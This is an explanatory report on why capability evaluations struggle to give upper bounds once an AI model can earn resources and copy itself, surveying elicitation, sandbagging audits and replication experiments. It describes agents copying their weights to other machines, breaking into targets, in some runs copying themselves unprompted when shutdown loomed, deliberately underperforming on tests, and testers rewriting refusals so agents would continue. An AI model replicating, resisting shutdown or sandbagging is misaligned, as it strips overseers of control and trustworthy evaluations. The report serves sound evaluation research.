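# Why capability evaluations become harder to bound once an AI model can acquire resources and replicate

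## How can a test show what an AI model cannot do?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these evaluations to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, or could cause serious harm on its own. A poor result often counts as a reason to release the model, on the reasoning that a model that failed the tasks is probably too weak to do the damage. That reasoning requires an upper bound, a justified claim that the model's ability does not exceed a stated level under any conditions it will realistically meet.

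Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, argued that upper bounds on a model's capabilities may become much harder to establish once it can gain resources and copy itself without human help, an ability they named autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The paper came from ARC Evals, an evaluation organisation now called METR. Upper bounds are already difficult to establish for models without this ability, because concluding that a model cannot do a task from its failure on a test requires assumptions about the task, the testers and the people who will later use the model.

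### Models, agents and budgets

A current AI model consists of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers make it act by adding a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in steps. The model and its scaffold together are called an agent. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built in 2023, the model wrote down its reasoning and chose an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carried out the action and added the result to the text that the model read at the next step. The same weights with a different scaffold make a different agent, sometimes a far more capable one.

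Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test. Testers rewrite prompts, add tools, allow more attempts, improve the scaffold, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on examples of the task). The model's resource budget is everything it has to work with: computing power, money, time, tools, attempts and the number of copies at work. Testers compare the model's performance with a danger threshold, a level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter protection of the weights against theft.

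Evaluators often express general ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled professionals on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The scale also has an upper limit. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues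 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### From a failure to an inability

An agent that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, but the scaffold may also have discarded information the model needed, the testers may have stopped the run too early, or the model may have held back. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, evaluators have to rule out every explanation except lack of ability, and then show that, after release, users will not supply what was missing.

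An inability argument is a case that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out one such argument in detail for cyberattacks. It takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways already write safety cases. In the paper, inability means that the system could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place, so the argument does not rely on filters or monitoring.

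Such a test begins with a harmful scenario described precisely enough to test. Goemans and colleagues build each scenario from an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and the danger is that the AI model enables this person to perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers look for the scenarios that require the least skill but would still cause unacceptable damage. If the model is too weak for those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in scenarios that require more skill.

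Testers cannot responsibly let a model attack a power grid, so they need a substitute task. Ideally, the task is easier than the attack, and nobody could carry out the attack without being able to do it. A model that cannot do the task therefore cannot carry out the attack. Choosing a task only because it is difficult would not show this, since a model could do badly in a mathematics contest and still write working attack code.

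Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must get into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They propose separate sets for discovering vulnerabilities and exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators would have people at both skill levels attempt the same exercises with only an internet search to help them. The model would count as safe on this scenario if a non-expert using it scored below the apprentices. However, an evaluator under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on. Volunteers in a study may also try less hard than real attackers, or work under different constraints. And a model with middling scores on separate skills might combine them into a capability that no single score measures.

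METR's early work gives a clearer example of tasks that are necessary for ARA but easier than it. Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a language model on a rented server, and were fairly confident that any agent capable of ARA could do most or all of them. Their four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, completed only the easiest. The researchers reasonably inferred that these four agents were far from capable of ARA, and they limited the inference to those agents. They wrote that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since other people could build better agents from the same weights.

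Elicitation has to close part of that gap before a failed test counts as evidence of inability. Goemans and colleagues say the effort required depends on the attacker. A modest effort may be enough for amateurs, but for capable attackers, testers should refine prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning in repeated rounds on a practice set, until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings diminishing returns. They should also keep records of the runs for independent reviewers. If the model still scores below the threshold, the developer has the evidence needed for the argument.

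Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list as a separate claim that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even though it may learn during that time and people may modify it. A developer can support this claim by watching for new methods and withdrawing the model if one makes it dangerous, but this works only while the weights are secure. A developer can also rely on a safety margin, the gap between the ability measured in a test and the ability that would be dangerous. To measure the margin, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model on easier versions and component parts of the dangerous task. If a model can do only the first two in a series of increasingly hard tasks that ends with an autonomous cyberattack, the margin is the distance from the second task to the last. Goemans and colleagues create a margin by setting the threshold low, so that an unforeseen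 improvement does not necessarily make the model dangerous.

### One budget and every budget

A little notation, which is this report's own, makes the weak point of the argument easier to find. Let C(m, b) be the ability of model m with resource budget b, when someone uses that budget as well as possible, and let T be the danger threshold. A well-run test that the model fails supports the statement

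C(m, b_test) < T

for the one budget that the testers provided. The upper bound is the much wider statement

C(m, b) < T for every budget b that the model will realistically meet.

To get from the narrow statement to the wide one, a tester has to know the largest budget that the model will meet, b_max. Someone with a larger budget can always leave part of it unused, so C never falls as b grows, and it is enough to show that C(m, b_max) lies below T. If testers can afford b_max, they can test at that budget directly. Usually they cannot, and then they also need to know how ability grows with budget. Suppose they can show that going from b_test to b_max adds at most an amount G. The bound then holds if

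C(m, b_test) + G < T,

or, put differently, if the safety margin is larger than G. In practice the margin must cover something else as well, because testers never observe C. They observe the score from the best method they have found so far, which may lie well below it.

Recent measurements give a rough idea of G for one kind of budget, the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a model may read and write while it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security firm Irregular each ran their own cyber tasks with far larger limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit was raised from 10 million to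 50 million tokens. To illustrate what this means for thresholds, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

A straight line through those two points on a logarithmic scale rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. Suppose the danger threshold were a success rate of 50%. The model would reach only about 35% with 100 million tokens, but it would cross the threshold with about 650 million. A tester therefore has an upper bound if they know that no user will use more than 100 million tokens. Without a known limit on token use, they have no upper bound, however accurately they have measured the line. An ordinary user could afford the larger number of tokens, since AISI paid around $10 on average for a run with the 50-million limit.

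The line also varies between kinds of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, which consists of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gains varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair benchmark whose usual limit is already high, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. On capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. The paper concludes that evaluators should report ability as a function of computing power, the curve C(m, b), instead of as a single score. It adds that a flat curve applies only to its own test procedure, and that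 other scaffolds or tools could still produce larger gains.

### Weak elicitation and later improvements

A model can score far below its ability for reasons that have little to do with the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's best score with each of two scaffolds on the same games. It scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The lower score cost about $26,000 to obtain and the higher one about $19,000. With the standard scaffold and a lower reasoning-effort setting, ARC Prize spent about $48,000 and obtained 38.6%. Money spent is therefore a poor stand-in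 for b, and spending more does not guarantee that a tester will get closer to C.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced the same problem in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI's engineers changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The engineers had looked for a fault because the low score did not fit the model's results in mathematics and other games. A tester without those other results could easily have taken 13.3% as the model's level of ability. Puzzle games are not dangerous tasks, and a careful safety tester would probably have started from the developer's own scaffold. Still, the size of the gap supports the rule in *Frontier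 Lag* (2026) that a claim about ability applies only to one testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the ability was elicited.

Evaluators sometimes choose test conditions they know will lower scores, to keep a test affordable or a scale usable. AISI measured cyber time horizons with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks, and without the cap models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Results from such a test are useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of the most that any of them can do.

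A model can also be improved after it is tested. Kinniment and colleagues note that further fine-tuning, better scaffolds and prompts, and custom tools could turn the same base model into a more dangerous agent. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose may strengthen a dangerous ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that a model might use other models, released later, as tools. A developer that keeps the weights can repeat the tests and withdraw the model. This is not possible with an open-weight model, because people can go on copying and modifying the weights, so the original argument would have to anticipate everything they might do.

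### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also deliberately hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, for instance to avoid retraining or extra safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to find out whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three could perform normally, but the team gave them distracting habits, such as heavy use of double negatives. A second team had to find the models that were holding back.

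The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one that was underperforming and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training was more useful for showing what a model cannot do, because a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both underperforming models to full performance. Models that had not been underperforming sometimes improved too, so the method was poor at identifying those that had. This is acceptable to a tester who wants an upper bound, since the aim is to see a model's full ability regardless of what was hiding it.

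Taylor and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this. A model that underperforms until it is given a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms because of its own goals. Both of their underperforming models also came from a single base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Training helped only when the demonstration came from the same task. Barnett and Thiergart had raised a related objection a year earlier, that testers cannot demonstrate what no human knows how to do, such as a kind of attack nobody has thought of yet.

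Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations because it rewards a model's own successful attempts. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a safety case is stronger if a dangerous ability does not appear even after this training, but a model that recognises the training might avoid the successful attempts that would be rewarded. Evidence from training is therefore strongest for tasks that humans can demonstrate, and it weakens as models move beyond those tasks.

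### Whether evaluations can give upper bounds at all

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can only give lower bounds on a model's abilities. They say more thorough testing will not change this as long as testers judge ability from behaviour, because nobody has a principled way to tell when a test has drawn out everything a model can do. They cite a benchmark for exploiting a common type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% on several. They add that a model may pick up a missing skill from material it reads during a task, so it may succeed at the whole task even if it failed tests of each component. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls their view "by now a commonplace", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*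 (2026) finds it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform certain dangerous tasks.

A test can justify the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model fails at much easier tasks. Clymer and colleagues observe that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the evidence is its failure at tasks far easier than causing one. They concede that one cannot strictly rule out a scaffold that would make it dangerous, but the large margin makes such a scaffold very improbable, which is enough to justify the claim. They therefore rate inability arguments as potentially strong. The jump from 5% to 100% is compatible with this, because a model that succeeds in 5% of cases on the dangerous task itself had almost no margin to begin with.

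Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers in terms of probability. If a model produces a harmful result in one run out of a hundred, the chance that 300 independent runs all come out clean is about 5%, so 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is lower. If the rate were one in 100,000, all 300 runs would come out clean more than 99% of the time, so a clean result would be almost no evidence against that rate. In Kaur's analysis, the lowest rate that a clean result can rule out is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. The calculation assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. It gives an upper bound on the rate of harm under the test conditions, and a tester still needs an argument about b_max to extend that bound to other conditions.

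The reply works best for weak models, and the margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for more advanced systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that such arguments will eventually fail, and that developers will then have to argue that a system capable of harm will reliably not cause it.

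Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception that matters for models near the threshold. If the danger is human misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and permission to fine-tune. The budget and skill of the strongest likely attacker then set b_max. The exception no longer holds if the weights leak, and it is doubtful when the attackers are states, whose abilities are secret. It also does not cover a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester drew out. The template by Goemans and colleagues covers threats from people who use a model as a tool and leaves threats from autonomous systems to later research.

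## Why does that get harder once a model can acquire resources and copy itself?

Every upper bound described so far depends on an estimate of how much computing power, money and time people will give a model. Kinniment and colleagues worried about a model that could get these for itself. Once a system is capable of ARA, they wrote, "placing bounds on a system's capabilities may become significantly more difficult". They explained why in a few paragraphs of background to their tests, but left out several steps of the argument.

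### What ARA includes and what it leaves out

In their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn money, whether by freelance work or by crime
- turn money or other assets into computing power
- set up its weights and scaffold on new machines, and make itself better
- notice when a strategy is failing and try a different one

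The words "to the extent" make ARA a matter of degree, so anyone who wants a threshold has to choose a point on the scale. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a personal post by a researcher who worked with ARC Evals, attempts to set one. The agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and scaffold, and a modest sum of money. It meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends on its upkeep and use the surplus to set up replicas with roughly the resources it began with. It also has to cope with changes one might expect over a year, such as websites changing their CAPTCHAs or a competitor making its product harder to sell. Copies that depended on one source of income and could not adapt would die out when that source closed.

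Some definitions of self-replication cover only the copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. An agent could meet that definition on servers that its testers had already paid for. The testers would still have set its budget, so the difficulty that Kinniment and colleagues describe would not arise. Their argument applies only to a model that can get more computing power than anyone gave it.

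A model can meet the ARA threshold without being able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer's control, because escape is not one of the four required abilities. Kinniment and colleagues left it out because they wanted the threshold to bound the risk even after a leak or theft. In that situation, the agent may have easy access to its weights, and the people who took them can fine-tune the model for their own purposes. If the threshold required escape, a model too weak to break out of a well-guarded company would count as safe, even though it might be able to earn money and spread once stolen.

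In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023), the paper's corresponding author, had already mentioned stolen and leaked weights as one way for copies to start spreading. Another was an agent running through a developer's ordinary paid service, unnoticed among millions of customers. Unlike Kinniment and colleagues' definition of ARA, AISI's set of replication tests, RepliBench, includes extracting the weights from a controlled environment as one of four component abilities. A model that failed only on that component could still be capable of ARA under their definition.

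### The argument in four premises

Kinniment and colleagues ask what a system might accomplish with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The copies could spend their money on more copies and faster computation. They could also fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolds and possibly train more advanced successors, and they might work on the skills that matter for a catastrophe, such as bioweapons design. Even crude methods could do serious damage if enough copies used them. The paper's examples are ransomware, blackmail, manipulation and paying people to commit crimes. No tester can stage anything on this scale. The phishing attempt the paper describes in most detail involved only one agent and its subagents, which took more than a hundred actions.

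The paper does not number its premises. The summary of its argument below separates them so that each can be checked against the evidence.

1. The model can obtain resources and run copies of itself without human help.
2. The population of copies can grow large before its money runs out or someone stops it.
3. More time and more copies raise what the model can do.
4. The copies can improve themselves.

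If all four hold, an evaluator cannot assume that a bound from a test with a limited budget still applies in the conditions the model may meet later.

In the notation C(m, b), the premises about resources and population size concern b_max, the largest budget the model will have. If copies never earn enough to multiply, b_max stays close to what people supply. The premise about time and copies concerns how steeply C rises between the tested budget and b_max. If extra copies add nothing, the test result holds however large b_max is. The basic argument therefore needs the first three premises together. Self-improvement is a separate reason for doubt because it changes m, and a test of the original model gives no direct evidence about a modified one, even at a small budget.

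The premise about population size needs its own evidence, because a model can pass the ARA threshold without ever building a large population. The researcher's post explains that no laboratory can directly test whether a system would accumulate billions of dollars or survive a serious attempt to shut it down, so the proposed threshold makes several cautious assumptions. The agent only has to go from one copy to a few, and the evaluator assumes that it could continue to many. It only has to be plausibly resilient to opposition. Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, the agent is tested under favourable conditions. These assumptions are sensible for a warning threshold, where missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. But passing the threshold doesn't show that a model could run a million copies, and the argument about upper bounds depends on that stronger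 claim.

### A budget that depends on the ability in question

When the danger comes from human users, an evaluator can estimate b_max before testing the model. The cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues starts by specifying the attacker, for instance a technical non-expert. The evaluator can then use information about such people's finances to estimate how much they could spend on computing power.

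To put an upper limit on a model's abilities, an evaluator needs a limit on its budget. For a model capable of ARA, the largest budget is whatever the model can earn, borrow or steal, which depends on those same abilities, so the reasoning becomes circular.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's contextual capabilities from its reachable capabilities. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do with the resources and opportunities it has now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with anything it could eventually obtain from its present position. For example, a language model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers itself, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability. A test with a fixed budget covers only what the system can reach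 within that budget, while an upper bound has to cover everything it could reach after release. That bound is harder to set for a system that can acquire resources and copy itself, because it can keep extending what it can reach.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors review any decision to give a system more resources or wider access. That works as long as people make those decisions, but a model that rents its own servers gains resources without a human decision for auditors to review. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with models that covertly pursue their own goals, explains that inability arguments weaken as systems become more autonomous. A developer might argue that a system cannot cause some harm because it has no money or internet access, but a highly autonomous system could gain what it lacks without the developer intending it.

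Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the budget. Suppose a model scores 60 on a scale of dangerous ability when it has $1,000 worth of computing, the danger threshold is 75, and each tenfold rise in spending adds 5 points:

C(m, b) = 60 + 5 × log₁₀(b / $1,000)

An evaluator who is confident that no user will spend more than $100,000 can put an upper bound of 70 on the model's score, 5 points below the threshold. The model crosses the threshold at $1 million, and a population of copies with $100 million would score 85, so the bound fails. The model and the curve are the same in both cases, and the evaluator has measured the curve without error.

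The evaluator now has to find out whether a population of copies could obtain $1 million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copies with a score of 60 can obtain and keep a budget of $10,000, and that every 5 additional points multiply this amount by k. The $10,000 raises their score to 65, which lets them obtain more money, which raises the score again.

If k is 3, each round brings a smaller proportional gain than the one before. The budget goes from $10,000 to $30,000, then to about $51,000, and levels off at about $82,000. The score there is just under 70, so the upper bound holds. If k is 5, the budget levels off at about $2.1 million and the score at nearly 77, so the bound fails. If k is 10 or more, the calculation puts no limit on the budget's growth.

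Real earnings would not follow such a simple rule, but the example shows that the circle is not a logical contradiction. An evaluator who knew both curves, from money to ability and from ability to money, could work out where the process ends. To do that, the evaluator would need to know both curves well beyond the range of the test. The original test, with a score of 60 on $1,000, gives the same result whether k is 3, 5 or 10.

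A milder form of the loop already exists among human users, since a company can spend the profits from its AI on more AI. One reader made this point in reply to *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post from a researcher at a French AI safety centre. The reader imagined a firm whose agents earn money, rent more cloud servers and start new instances of themselves, while the managers keep enough control to shut down any that malfunction. This firm's budget also depends on how capable its model is, but an evaluator could ask to see its accounts, and a regulator could order its managers to stop. A population of copies outside human control has no such accounts or managers, so the evaluator would have to infer its budget from its abilities or from any traces it left.

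### One copy, a population and its descendants

The "system" in the sentence quoted at the start could be a single copy of the model, the whole population of copies, or the modified models that the population might produce. Kinniment and colleagues move between these meanings without separating them, but the argument that capabilities are hard to bound is different for each.

Each copy has the same weights as the model the evaluator tested, so with the same scaffold and budget it has the same ability, however many other copies exist. It can do better than the test result only if it gets more to work with, for instance by running longer or by receiving money, tools or finished work from other copies. A sound bound on one copy with a fixed budget therefore still holds after the model replicates, but it is hard to show that the budget will stay fixed.

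A population of copies can divide up a task, try many approaches at once and keep going for years. In the example, the population with $100 million exceeds the threshold this way, although no single copy with $1,000 scores more than 60. A test on one copy might also miss abilities that appear only in large groups. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that some capabilities may become apparent only after wide deployment, when a system interacts with millions of people and other AI systems. Testing groups of copies could tell an evaluator something about these abilities, but a test with a hundred copies would still leave uncertainty about what a million could do.

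A copy that fine-tunes itself or trains a successor produces a new model, m′, so the evaluator also needs a bound on C(m′, b). People can also modify a model after its release, such as an open-weight model, but the evaluator can at least ask how skilled those people are. When the model does the modifying, its skill as a modifier is again part of what the evaluator is trying to bound.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds that descendants might become more capable through selection. Copies that earn more, avoid detection better or resist interference would displace the others, so the population could become harder to stop even if no copy had planned it. Selection requires copies that differ from one another and pass their differences on, so it would not act on exact duplicates of the same weights running the same scaffold. The suggestion therefore depends on copies that change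 their weights or scaffolds, and so on the premise about self-improvement.

### Ability and harm

Kinniment and colleagues also say that it is much harder to bound the risks from a system that can spread large numbers of copies outside human control. If one copy can extort $100 a day through blackmail, one of the simple crimes they list, ten thousand copies would extort $1 million a day without any of them learning anything new. An evaluator could therefore judge each copy's skill at blackmail correctly and still badly underestimate the damage. A danger threshold based on the difficulty of an attack would not catch this, because the attack is no more difficult when ten thousand copies carry it out.

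Conversely, a population of copies might acquire a dangerous ability but do little harm because the authorities found the copies and shut them down first. The bound on harm would then hold even though the bound on ability had failed, and the evidence for the bound on harm would come from the strength of the defences.

*Autonomous replication and adaptation* gives reasons for concern that mix ability and harm. The post says an autonomous system could command billions of dollars if it took over a fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing industry. That bears on ability as well as harm, since the money buys computing power. The post also says such a system would have no human moral constraints. This matters a great deal for harm, but it concerns what the system would be willing to do, while a capability evaluation tests what it is able to do. Someone could accept every item on the post's list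 and still think testers could find a limit to the system's abilities.

### What would preserve an upper bound

Kinniment and colleagues wrote that setting upper bounds on a model's capabilities "may" become "significantly more difficult" once it can acquire resources and copy itself. They did not say it becomes impossible, and their argument would not support that conclusion.

The claim also applies only to models capable of ARA. If a model fails at tasks much easier than ARA, as the agents of 2023 did, an evaluator can reasonably conclude that it will not increase its own budget, and can go back to estimating what people will supply. This conclusion is itself an upper bound and has the usual weaknesses, but it is not circular, because whoever sets up the agent supplies its starting budget. Ruling out ARA therefore helps to protect the other upper bounds on the same model, but does not establish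 them. Barnes points out that a model could be a poor agent and still have the narrow scientific skill to help someone build a bioweapon.

An upper bound can still hold for a model capable of ARA if something outside the model limits the population's growth. In the spending example, if a shortage of computers for hire or police action kept every population below $1 million, the score would stay below 75 however good the copies were at making money. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* describes fully adaptive ARA as a point of no return, but predicts that the number of copies will plateau. A plateau is useful to an evaluator only if there are grounds for saying how high it is, since the example's model would stay below the threshold with a plateau at $500,000 but not at $5 million.

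A limit on returns to spending would work just as well. If the score stopped rising at 72, the copies could spend $100 million and remain below the threshold. The evaluator would then need good evidence that the curve stays flat at budgets far larger than the test's, but wouldn't need to estimate the population's size.

Even a limit on how fast the copies' budget could grow would help the evaluator. If the budget started at $1,000 and at most doubled every month, it would be at most $512,000 after nine months, for a score of 73.5, and could pass $1 million in the tenth. The evaluator could then claim that the model will not be dangerous for nine months, though not that it will never be dangerous. Whether nine months is enough depends on whether anyone could find and shut down the copies in that time.

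All three calculations assume that the copies don't change. Suppose instead that they improve themselves by 5 points at every level of spending, so that a descendant scores 65 with $1,000. It would then reach the danger threshold of 75 with $100,000, a tenth of the original figure. Copies whose budget doubled every month would have that much in the seventh month. A human user with $100,000 could also reach the threshold, although the evaluator had correctly judged such a user safe with the original model.

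## How close are current models to replicating on their own?

In 2023, evaluators had good reason to rule out ARA, because the agents they tested failed at much easier tasks. Models can now do most of the copying. It is less clear that they fully meet the first premise, which also requires them to obtain resources without help. In nearly every experiment, the researchers supplied the machines, left them easy to enter and told the model to replicate.

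### Tests of separate skills

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents once on each of twelve tasks. One of the easier tasks was to find a password in a set of files. Two of the hardest were to carry out a phishing attack on a volunteer and to fine-tune a language model to handle longer texts. The researchers judged both nearly as difficult as ARA. On all but the easiest tasks, the agents often made plausible plans and completed many of the steps, but then ran into a problem they couldn't solve. In the phishing task, one agent researched a stranger with the same name as the volunteer and tailored its email to that person.

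The agents also had help. For most tasks the researchers provided accounts with web services, which the agents often failed to create themselves. When a model refused, an overseer rewrote the refusal so that the model would continue. Even with this help, the agents fell well short. But Kinniment and colleagues wrote that, unless someone ran further tests during training, their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. They imagined those models as having about 100 times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods).

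Two years later, AISI researchers Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into many more pieces in *RepliBench*, which set 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of a developer's control, installing copies on new machines, and keeping hold of those machines. No model they tested could do everything self-replication requires, though models were improving at parts of it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. That score is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would score about 52%, if the attempts were independent.

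AISI reports that models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for instance at navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep their access to machines. One of the difficult tasks required an agent to deploy copies of itself across a network, and a copy then had to do the same. AISI also cautions that a model could pass every component task and still fail to replicate from start to finish. The tests were therefore useful as evidence that models could not replicate mainly while models still failed some of the necessary parts.

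Between April 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tested o1, o3-mini and Gemini 1.0 on skills that replication requires, and concluded that the models could do only a few of the key tasks. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, objected that the companies had not described their scaffolds in enough detail for anyone to check that conclusion.

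### From separate skills to a working copy

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole copying task instead. They combined 32 language models, nearly all of them open-weight, with a general-purpose scaffold and told each agent to replicate, without explaining how. The agent had to transfer the weights and scaffold to a second machine, identify any missing software there, and start a separate copy that answered requests. In ten trials each, 11 of the 32 models succeeded at least once, including one with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

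These models ranked below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on public benchmarks, so the result seems to contradict what the companies had found. Part of the explanation may be that the Fudan task did not require the agent to earn money, rent a server or break into one. The second machine was a container, a sealed-off environment on the same physical server, and the agent already had access to it. The experiment therefore shows self-replication only in the narrow sense of copying to a machine the agent could already use.

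In some further trials, the target machine lacked software, had a restricted network connection or had too little disk space, but the researchers still recorded at least some successful copies. They also gave agents an unrelated task in an environment with signs of a coming shutdown, and in some runs the agent copied itself without being told to. These trials are relevant to whether agents can change strategy when one fails, but they lasted hours at most, and nobody was trying to stop the agents.

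In May 2026, Air and colleagues, of the research organisation Palisade, added the break-in. Their agent received a single instruction, to get into a target machine and install a working copy there. The targets were web applications that the researchers had built with one easy flaw each and no further defences. A run counted as a success when the copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments in all, varying the wording, the targets and the scaffold. The main results, without the runs in which a model refused, were these:

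| Model | Weights it copied | Runs counted | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 |
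| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

Only nine months separate Claude Opus 4 from Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT models improved even more abruptly. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copy in 132 runs, and GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, produced one in every three runs. An evaluator who looked only at final success would have had no warning. The intermediate steps were more informative, because all the models got into the target at high rates and mostly failed at the installation that followed. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but only 26% of runs got as far as finding the model files it was supposed to copy.

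Excluding refusals is right for a test of ability, because a refusal doesn't show that a model is unable to replicate, but it makes some models look more likely to replicate than they were. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Including those runs would lower their success rates to 15% and 7%, respectively. Anyone with an open model's weights can usually train it not to refuse, so the rate that excludes refusals is the relevant one for open models.

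The table is also a poor basis for comparing the small open models with the large closed ones, because the two groups used different scaffolds. The open models worked as two agents, one to get into the target and another, starting with an empty memory, to do the copying. The Claude and GPT models did both jobs in one session. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4, for example, both scored 33%, but under these different setups.

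### Copies that make further copies

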